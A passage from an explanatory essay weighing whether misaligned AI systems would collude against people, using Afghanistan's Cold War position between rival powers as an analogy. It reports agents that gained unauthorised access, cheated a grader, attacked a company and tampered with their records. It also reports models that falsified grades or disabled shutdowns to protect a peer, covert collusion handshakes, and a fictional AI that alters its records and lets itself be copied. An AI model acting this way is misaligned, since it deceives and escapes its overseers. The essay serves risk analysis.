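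Yudkowsky gives the example of one AI that designs machines and another that checks the designs for people. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's goal is to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify this commitment, both do better by deceiving their human supervisors. Yudkowsky says systems of human-level intelligence can't do this verification, so this version of his argument concerns more advanced ones.

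AIs with conflicting aims could still agree to plot together against people. Suppose each of two AIs values controlling everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. A plot that was sure to succeed and gave each an even chance of control would be worth 0.5 to each. If the plot had only a 30 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 0.15, and a reliable reward from people worth 0.2 would be better. Drexler's measures are meant to lower the plot's chance of success, but each AI would also have to believe that people would deliver the reward.

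The rivals might not trust each other either. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that an AI's values may not be an explicit formula, and that the AI might deceive others about which code it is running. *AI 2027 Response* adds that a model's values may be too entangled with the rest of it to copy into a jointly built successor. Two rivals might then prefer to fight, or to hold a lottery over which of them survives.

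Thane Ruthenis thinks people would lose even without verified commitments. In *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*, he imagines a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The colonisers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet more often and understand each other better than either does with the tribe. Each learns what the tribe has offered the other and uses it in their wider negotiations. They make each other better offers than the tribe can, and divide its land. Ruthenis argues that AI systems could likewise negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with people.

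A critic quoted in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* objects that some systems would probably be partly aligned with human interests. Those systems might form a coalition around humanity, and the misaligned ones might form another against it. This is plausible, but it requires developers to have at least partly aligned some of their systems.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that the agents posted more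 than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most were about cheating the program that graded the agents, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The incident met most of the conditions that Drexler associates with collusion.

| Condition that favours collusion | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 took part |
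| The plot can survive refusals | Yes, most of the agents in the test never joined |
| Similar systems | Yes, one OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity |
| Free communication | OpenAI had not intended it, but the agents found a way |
| Repeated dealings that others can see | Yes, over several days |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Yes, through the message board |

These agents were not rivals. Many had received impossible tasks, so they had a common interest in fooling the grader. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents "didn't free ride", although the investigation also found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

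The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems with opposing aims would ally against us, but stronger evidence that developers can fail to keep systems apart. Drexler's approach relies partly on that separation. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to catch collusion either. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) tested whether agents could start colluding over a public channel, and some leading models managed "covert handshakes" at rates well above chance.

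Other experiments tested whether one AI would report honestly on another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as grading another model's work when a low grade would lead to that model's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other model, for example by falsifying the assessment or disabling the shutdown. They did so even when they knew the other model had been uncooperative.

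A replication suggests that this behaviour reflects leniency towards colleagues of any kind rather than loyalty among AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes replacing the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Such leniency is still a problem for anyone relying on one AI to expose another.

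### Whether the rivals need consent

Drexler, Yudkowsky and Ruthenis do not discuss Afghanistan in these essays, and the comparison that follows is not theirs.

Each superpower mainly wanted to keep the other from controlling Afghanistan. The easiest way to do so was to deal with a government that stayed out of both camps, which gave Afghan ministers bargaining power. Their consent mattered only while force looked like a worse option than bargaining, and by December 1979 Soviet leaders no longer thought it was.

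AI systems currently need people to supply chips, electricity and money, and developers decide which systems to run. But the agents in the July incident used computing resources that belonged to others and gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system without permission. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a fictional scenario written in early 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A commenter on it suggests that consent would stop mattering once armed force loyal to an AI could prevent anyone from taking its resources.

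People are also less united than the Afghan government was. A company or government might make its own deal with an AI system if it feared a competitor would do so first. The Soviet Union kept in contact with Taraki and Karmal while aiding Daoud, and rival AI systems could play people off against one another in the same way.

### Whether one rival supplies the defences

Daoud got almost all his weapons from the Soviet Union, and officers trained to use them overthrew him. People may come to depend similarly on AI systems to guard computer networks and check other AI systems for misbehaviour.

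They already do so to some extent. Wijk and his colleagues had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied for free. The same model had taken part in the incident, and Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent. The model missed some cases where agents had tampered with their records. The investigators think this was mostly because the tampering was so complex.

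In the 2026 scenario, an AI called Agent-4 handles cybersecurity for its developer. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4 because it hopes to find an ally in China. The American government then orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI to test each other. The rival AI correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records, and the human experts find the results ambiguous. They learn enough for the president to shut Agent-4 down, but by then copies exist elsewhere.

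People have a better chance than Daoud did of finding a second supplier, since changing software is usually easier than re-equipping an army. But a second AI system would add little protection if it made the same mistakes as the first or had reasons to cover for it.

### Whether the weaker bidder stays

The United States cut its aid in the 1960s when it no longer feared losing Afghanistan, which left Afghan ministers with less to bargain with. An AI with far-reaching aims would be less likely to lose interest in what people control. The greater danger is that it would fall too far behind its rival to protect anyone or make a credible offer.

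Competition between AI systems could end quickly. In Afghanistan, nearly fourteen years passed between the peak of American aid and the coup of 1978. In the scenario, one of the three leading American AI companies absorbs another and receives most of the third's computing power in about a month. People could try to preserve the competition by giving the weaker system more computing power, whereas Afghan ministers could do little to revive American interest. But if the weaker system were also misaligned, this would strengthen a second dangerous system.

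### Whether the rivals settle without the weaker party

Britain and Russia settled Afghanistan's status in 1907 without consulting the Afghans, but they left the country intact. The United States and the Soviet Union never joined forces against Afghanistan.

The Afghan case gives little support to the prediction that rivals will unite against the weaker party. The superpowers recognised the Afghan strategy, as the colonisers do in Ruthenis's story, but they gave aid anyway. Fazal's argument about buffer states points to a different danger, that an AI system would seize control because it expected a rival to do so first.

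But Afghanistan had little that the superpowers wanted. AI systems might want the computers, energy and land that people hold, and could divide these among themselves. In that respect people would be more like the tribe in Ruthenis's story than like the Afghans. The scenario ends in such a division, though people still get something. According to the commenter, a treaty allows one AI up to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another up to 50 per cent, and leaves the rest for human institutions to distribute.

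### Where the comparison fails

Afghans could inflict heavy losses on an occupying army, as the British and the Soviets learned. People might have no equivalent power over AI systems that did not need to keep soldiers among them. For now people can switch the machines off, but unlike a guerrilla war, which can begin after an invasion, this does little good once the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

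Both patrons were states run by humans with similar abilities. An Afghan minister could judge American motives about as well as a Soviet diplomat could, and the superpowers often misread each other and had no way to prove their intentions. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that advanced AI systems could prove their intentions to each other but not to us. If he is right, people would have much less room to manoeuvre than the Afghans had. Nobody has yet shown that such proof is possible between systems as complex as today's models.

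People are better placed than Afghan ministers in another respect. The ministers had to deal with the superpowers as they were, while people still decide which AI systems to build, what to train them for and which of them may communicate. Enforcing those decisions is harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages within two days of the start of the test.
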